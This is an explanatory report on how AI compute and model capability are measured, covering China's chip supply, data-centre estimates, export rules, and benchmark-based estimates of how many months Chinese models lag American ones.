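Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces much of the public data on compute, bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit arithmetic, which is imprecise but good enough for much AI work. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed / H100's peak 8-bit speed)

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies this method to the chips that Chinese buyers have legally bought from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD.

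| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | 0.19 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 | 0.66 |
| All | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | 0.24 |

The conversion reduces the count from almost two million chips to fewer than half a million. Like a military force score based only on firepower, it ignores other factors, three of which matter a lot.

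*Networking* is how fast chips exchange data. Developers train a large model across thousands of chips that must keep sending one another results, so slow links leave the chips idle. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that were fast at both arithmetic and networking. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has slower links than the H100 but still counts as a full H100 because its arithmetic speed is roughly the same.

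*Memory* matters most for inference. When the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counts as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal purchases are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, nearly four times the total in the table.

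Software determines how much of a chip's speed engineers can use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. By its specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, or five H20s, but ChinaTalk rates it slightly below a single H20 for training. Both comparisons can be right only if poor software and networking waste most of the 910C's speed.

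That rating may be too harsh. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese engineers can keep a very large cluster of domestic chips working, though perhaps not efficiently.

Good software helps owners of Nvidia chips too. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports on a benchmark that compares how fast different systems train the same models. Between rounds, software tuning made Nvidia's systems 20 to 85 percent faster on the same hardware, depending on the model. One developer could therefore train almost twice as fast as another with identical chips.

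### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Outsiders can't count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how analysts use such images to estimate the number of chips.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units to calculate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. The estimate for the four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, which broadly supports the estimate, though the substation also has to power the cooling and the generators may not cover everything.

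Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) next identifies which buildings were running from water vapour, parked cars and blurred colours over the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans are turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI also allows for empty racks, because only about 76 percent of those in the area reportedly hold servers. That leaves 170 megawatts in use.

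Satellite images can't show which chips produce the heat, so Epoch AI inferred the mix from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between selling a chip and installing it. It estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these 113,000 chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. It has 550,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hardwareluxx. Horinger has about a fifth as many chips, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its compute at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

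Huang asked why China couldn't connect four or ten times as many chips, since it has so much energy. A rough calculation based on Horinger suggests that matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs and 2.4 gigawatts of power. China could supply that much power. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) cites an estimate that it has 24 gigawatts of working data centres, compared with 56 in the United States. But ChinaTalk expects Huawei to make only 300,000 to 600,000 910Cs in 2026, so matching Colossus 2 would take two and a half to five years of production at that rate.

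China looks much closer to the United States in data-centre power than in compute. It has 43 percent of the American total in gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The two measures differ partly because Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same electricity.

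### A separate exchange rate for inference

A language model writes its answer one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chips have to read from memory the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the speed and cost of this process as depending on arithmetic, how fast data comes out of memory, how fast it moves between chips, and fixed delays.

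Memory matters even more for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and build up a long record of each one. Suppose two chips have the same arithmetic speed, and so count as the same number of H100-equivalents. After loading their share of the model, one has 40 gigabytes of memory free and the other has 160. If each task's record takes up 10 gigabytes, the first chip can hold 4 tasks at once and the second can hold 16.

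Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an alternative for Epoch AI, the *Inference Performance Index*, which takes memory and communication between chips into account. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at the same time on a standard job for agents. In this job, each request starts with about 262,000 tokens already in memory, and the model processes about 1,000 more, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

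On this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip counts as eight H200s, which are from the previous generation. Its advantage in peak arithmetic speed is far smaller. The B200, a close relative of the GB300, is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H200.

How fast the world's compute seems to be growing also depends on the unit. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit arithmetic speed rose 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided half of the world's arithmetic speed but 73 percent of its capacity for agents, or about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as all other chips combined. The next generation should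 bring a smaller jump of about 2.2 times per chip.

The index still measures what hardware could do in theory and leaves out software. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with a model called Kimi K3, the chip handled only about half as much work as predicted. A GB300 is still worth eight H200s if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but only four if engineers have had time to bring the H200 up to its predicted performance.

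The ratios would also change with the job. Short questions need much less memory than long agent tasks, so older chips would do better on them. The index is a good guide for a company that runs agents, but it can't replace H100-equivalents for training.

### Two ways to estimate China's compute

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to China. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips, and Nick Corvino added up the work those chips do. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

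Zakaria's total has four parts: chips bought legally, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Legal purchases are the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. Zakaria's simulation for 2025 gave a middle estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic and rented chips make up the remaining 1.9 million or so. Zakaria was 90 percent confident that the total lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

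Corvino's calculation, in the second ChinaTalk article, starts with inference. By rough estimates, chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would together need about 237,000 H100s running constantly at full speed. Business use is the largest category at 50,000, based on the assumption that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much AI as American ones. Some categories need far fewer. About 300 million people who ask a few short questions a day, for example, need only around 1,000 H100s between them.

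Training comes in bursts, so Corvino estimated a year's total. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model, raised this by half because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute, and then allowed for many more runs and experiments at other organisations. The total was 298 million H100-hours. If training chips are busy for four months a year and run at 80 percent of capacity in that time, each provides 2,336 hours. The rest is arithmetic:

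Chips for inference: 237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 430,900

Chips for training: 298 million / 2,336 ≈ 127,600

Chips in operation: 430,900 + 127,600 ≈ 558,500

Whole fleet: 558,500 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 0.55 is Corvino's estimate of how heavily inference chips are used while in service. The 0.20 is his estimate of the share of China's whole fleet operating at any time, since other chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for their next job. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies the answer by five. Corvino based that share on conversations and commonly suggested figures, and considered anything from 10 to 30 percent possible.

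| Share of the fleet in operation | Estimated fleet, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

Corvino also thought inference chips might work at 40 to 70 percent of capacity. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a fleet of 1.6 to 7.2 million. The close match with Zakaria's total is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right, because a slightly different guess about idle chips would have eliminated the match. Corvino acknowledged that both might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

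Comparing the number of chips with their listed uses also casts doubt on the 20 percent. Averaged over a year, training uses the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s running constantly. Inference adds 237,000, for a total of 271,000, less than a tenth of what 2.8 million could do. Companies that pay smugglers for chips are unlikely to leave so many idle. Either Corvino's list of uses leaves out a lot of work, or China had fewer chips than both estimates suggest.

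### Later estimates

Using a new model built in November 2026, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad, or roughly a fifth of China's supply. That implies a total supply of about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. In April, rented chips made up more than a third of the total, or about a million, so the amount rented probably rose even as its share fell. But some of the change may come from the new model rather than new chips.

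24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports a Chinese government institute's estimate that China's AI compute reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The total equals about 1.3 million H100s if these are 8-bit operations, or about 2.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 does half as fast. Both figures are well below the roughly 4.8 million that ChinaTalk's model implies for chips inside China, perhaps because the institute counts fewer sites.

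These totals also differ in how they count rented chips. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, a count by location assigns the chip to Malaysia, a count by owner assigns it to Singapore, and a count by user assigns it to China. Epoch AI's estimate that China has received 10 percent of the world's compute is a count by location, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

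### Large clusters and rented chips

ChinaTalk's November model includes a second total for *frontier-usable* compute, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips because small, scattered sites are poor for training a leading AI model.

Rented chips make up a third of this smaller, frontier-usable total because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. If all 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents qualify, the total is about 3.6 million. The other 2.4 million must then be in China, so only about half of the 4.8 million H100-equivalents there are in large enough clusters. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative.

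The 2,000-chip threshold is low by current standards. A cluster of that size would need about 58 days to provide the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, a 2024 model. Nvidia used 10,240 GB300s in the training benchmark Hardwareluxx describes, and the Chinese institute counts 52 centres in China with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A higher threshold might well make rented chips look even more important.

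Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres with likely Chinese tenants, and about 94 percent of their compute is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that Chinese developers use chips like these for their best work. DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. These developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

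Chinese companies can use rented compute only as long as governments allow it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute the rule actually stops, growth in China's frontier-usable compute will be a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five or six months behind.

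The rule may stop much less than that. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. An inspector would find it hard to tell whether a chip was recommending videos or training a language model. For now the rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

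Smuggling is another way around the rule. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and planned to rent data-centre space in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. An analyst comparing the two countries should probably give one total for China with the rented chips and one without them.

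### What the leading developers use

Companies are easier to compare than countries because some disclose how much power their chips use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines these disclosures with financial filings and data-centre estimates. It covers the compute each developer used for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

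| Developer | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. DeepMind's range is especially wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Counting by owner would give a very different ranking, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

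OpenAI's figures also show why power is a poor measure of growth in compute. The company's power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a nine- to tenfold increase. Its compute rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

The order may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and that its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026. The gap looks smaller than it was, but OpenAI's spending has also been growing, so by the third quarter its annual rate may have been above $50 billion. SpaceX has also expanded quickly. Colossus 2 alone has nearly twice as much compute as SpaceXAI used in December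 2025, but SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A country's total compute says little about how much any single developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's compute goes to users other than frontier labs. The same is surely true in China, where companies such as ByteDance also need chips to recommend videos. If five Chinese developers shared all of China's frontier-usable compute equally, each would have about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI used a year earlier.

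Developers also divide their compute between building models and serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, so a laboratory with no customers could have matched OpenAI's research and training with about half as many chips.

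## Comparing AI models: test scores and months of lag

Two developers with the same number of chips can train very different models, because one has better data, better methods or fewer failed experiments. Many analysts therefore prefer to compare the models themselves, by giving each one the same problems and counting how many it solves. Unlike a chip count, these scores reflect how well each developer used its chips.

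Researchers call a set of such problems a *benchmark*, and there are dozens of them. Models may rank differently on different benchmarks, old benchmarks become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and few models have been tested on all of them. To measure the overall gap between two models, an analyst has to combine the results.

### Item response theory

The US government tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which combines results with a method from school examinations. *Item response theory* takes a table of which students answered which questions correctly, and estimates from it both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the chance that a model succeeds at a task as:

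P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 percent of the time if its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, and 88 percent of the time if by 2. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ.

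CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, and a 200-point lead by about three. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve 91 percent of them.

The formula uses only the difference between θ and δ. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted chances would stay the same. The scale therefore has no true zero, and a model that scores 1,200 is not twice as able as one that scores 600.

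Like force scores, the method also has the problem that its results depend on the choice of weights. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Giving software more weight than school mathematics could produce different scores from the same answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses overall benchmark scores instead of results on single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise from near 0 to near 100 percent as models improve. The team used about 40 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of around 200 models.

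If some models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores can be used to compare models tested on only one or the other. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and 5 percent on a hard one, and a new model, tested only on the hard one, scores 50 percent. If both benchmarks have the same slope, the new model should score about 95 percent on the easy benchmark.

Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models. Some results come from developers, who may report only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

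A single score rests on the assumption that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, which Ho and colleagues admit is too simple. A highly specialised model can have a low score and still be excellent in its own field.

### How a score becomes months

A gap of 8 points on such an index is hard to interpret, so analysts usually convert it into a *capability lag*, the number of months between one actor reaching a level of performance and another reaching it. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model clearly passed it until May 2024, so the lag then was 14 months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

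The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. An estimate made on the day of a big Chinese release therefore measures the lag at its lowest.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, counting an open model as level if the closed model's lead was too small to be statistically clear. The lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

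Over the same period the gap averaged 8 points. The best score on the index rose from 130 in June 2024 to about 158 in April 2026, or roughly 1.3 points a month. At that pace, 8 points is about six months of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores have grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. At the earlier pace, 8 points would have been a lag of nearly a year. The lag in months can therefore shrink even if the gap in points stays the same.

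All these figures measure gaps that have already closed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later. That lag measures how old R1's abilities were when it appeared. A government that wants to know how soon China will match today's best American model can only guess that it will take about as long as last time.

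### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains, and published the results in May. The model scored 800, while OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

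| Benchmark | Task | Public | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
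| Three mathematics competitions | School mathematics | Yes | 96–100% | 96–97% |

A gap of 460 points should make GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about 14 times DeepSeek's. In practice, the gap was wide in hacking, abstract puzzles and one software test, but almost zero in mathematics. DeepSeek and CAISI could therefore honestly report different conclusions, near parity and an eight-month lag, by emphasising different results in the same table.

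CAISI relied partly on *held-out* tests, whose questions are not public. Public questions may have appeared in a model's training data, or its developer may have tuned it to do well on that kind of question. DeepSeek did much worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and on the ARC-AGI-2 set, both of which are held out.

Test difficulty probably explains part of DeepSeek's wider gap on the held-out tests, which were among the hardest, so the gap is weaker evidence that public scores overstate its ability. When two models both score above 95 percent, as they did in mathematics, the test can't show which is better. DeepSeek's gap was widest on the hacking benchmark, which is hard but public (CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks).

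The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which has broader evidence, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some of the private results may exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for, and because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly. But it would take a lot of such errors to explain the four-month difference between the private and public results.

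### Budgets and bias

Modern models can keep working on a problem for a very long time, so a tester has to decide when to stop them. CAISI capped each attempt at most of the longer tasks with a budget of *weighted tokens*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the formula:

Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model working as an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads a million, rereading them so often that its total input is ten million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000 tokens. That is within the million CAISI allowed for PortBench but over the 500,000 it allowed for SWE-Bench Verified.

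The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with different models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated cyberattack with a limit of 100 million tokens. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With $85 for each model, DeepSeek could use about 70 times as many tokens as Claude. The extra tokens would help if DeepSeek fails because it runs out of them, but they would mostly be wasted if it gets stuck at a step it can't do.

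CAISI has also been accused of national bias. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda, and objects that CAISI shows the gap widening while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Their estimates of the gap's size also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index to put DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind.

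The way CAISI ran the tests shows little sign of bias. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. When it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, it used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics. The scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

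The choice of what to test leaves more room for bias. A government worried about hacking will give it a lot of weight, and hacking is where Chinese models have been weakest. In July, CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off so that they wouldn't refuse tasks. That is right for measuring what the models can do, but it raises American scores above what an ordinary customer would get. The British institute's results provide a partial check, though Britain isn't neutral either. In July, both institutes judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

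### The gap that Stanford called closed

By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026.

The 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

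On this kind of scale, as on CAISI's, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A lead of 39 points therefore gives:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So the American model should win about 56 of every 100 votes. That is a small lead, but 2.7 percent doesn't measure it, because the zero on Arena's scale is as arbitrary as the one on CAISI's. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would become 39 / 464, or 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6 percent.

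The leading American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. Stanford's phrase "effectively closed" and the usual estimates of a lag of several months can therefore describe much the same gap.

Votes also tend to understate differences in ability between models. If someone asks for a recipe and both models give a good one, the vote depends on taste, even if only one could do a difficult proof. Stanford HAI raises another doubt, citing research suggesting that some developers have adapted their models to Arena.

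News reports still express the gap between Chinese and US AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent.

A percentage gap makes more sense when the score is the share of questions answered correctly, because a score of zero then means no correct answers. But the gap still depends on how hard the questions are. If one model solves 80 of 100 problems and another solves 60, the second is 25 percent behind. If the test adds 100 easy problems that both can solve, the second is only 11 percent behind, though neither model has changed.

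### Kimi K3 and the estimates since July

The Chinese company Moonshot AI renewed the argument on 16 July 2026 when it released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

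Kimi K3 scored 1,679 in front-end coding against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. This 48-point lead is a little larger than the American lead in Stanford's figures, and corresponds to winning about 57 percent of votes between the two models. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, however, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models came close to 90.

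Even Moonshot's own results didn't show that it had caught up with the US frontier. Its Kimi K3 model beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of the model's hacking ability by the British and American institutes. In one test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven. In another test, with 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws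 on average. These results are preliminary and cover only hacking, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on the 41 flaws alone, so they can't show how far behind it was in general.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He added that its published scores all came from running it at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than its rivals.

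More careful estimates exist for the two Chinese models that came just before it. The table shows how many months they were behind the best American or closed models at release.

| Basis | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | About 2 | 2 or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index, as converted by yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
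| UK AISI, simulated company network | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, all domains | 8 | 6 |

A change in tests may account for some of the two months that China seems to gain between April and June in CAISI's figures. CAISI's July assessment dropped abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weak points. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek on the held-out PortBench, scoring 42 percent against DeepSeek's 44.

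Each British comparison uses the same tests throughout. UK AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general estimate of four to eight months. The institute says it may slightly underrate open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

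Chinese models were still far behind the best American ones, despite the shorter lag. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. In CAISI's testing on the browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2 had matched February's best models fairly quickly, but it had not begun to close the gap that opened in April.

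By late November the American lead looked larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That put China 28 percent behind, less than two months after China Daily had reported a gap of 3 percent. Part of the increase comes from changes to the index, because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

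Estimates of the lag in months have changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models, and an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months if China is held back by limits on chips and on *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. In December, *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Six to seven months is probably the best overall estimate for general ability at the end of 2026, with a shorter lag in some kinds of coding and a longer one on hard tests that developers haven't seen.

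Many people still believe that China has caught up or soon will. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, blames this partly on people confusing model capability with other things, such as electricity supply and the number of engineers.

### What public tests miss

Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which would make the true gap larger than Epoch's index shows. A developer that uses a private model in its own research benefits months before the model appears in any public ranking.

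Dating models by their release can also distort the measured lag. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and spends four months testing it before release in May. A Chinese developer finishes an equally good model in September and releases it at once. The lag between releases is four months, but the lag between the finished models is eight. If the Chinese developer had delayed its release instead, the lag between releases would overstate the lag between the finished models.

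A model's score also depends on its tools and settings. For longer tasks, testers put the model inside a *scaffold*, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores for the same models, and CAISI thinks its scaffold, instructions and token budget are the likely reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on the browser flaws in CAISI's July assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. That difference is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

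Testers can either give every model the same scaffold and budget, as CAISI did, or let each developer choose the set-up that suits its model. Using the same set-up is fair but may suit some models better than others. Tailoring it comes closer to measuring the most each model can do, but also favours the developer that spends most on preparing for the test. The identical set-up seems better for comparing models, and the tailored one for judging what a determined user could do with them. Neither measures how well a model does messy office work, where the lag may well be longer than on any benchmark.

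## From AI models to useful work: staff, deployment and adoption

An AI model is useful only when someone gives it a job and can rely on the result. Some scholars therefore think a company's or country's strength in AI depends more on the work people get done with AI than on the quality of its best model. The amount of work done depends on whether models can finish real jobs and how many firms, offices and military units have learned to use them.

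### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI tests models on work from its own office, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with 11 tasks and six models. The graders used a *rubric*, a list of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. A model's score is the share of the requirements it meets. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI would be happy to leave the task to the model.

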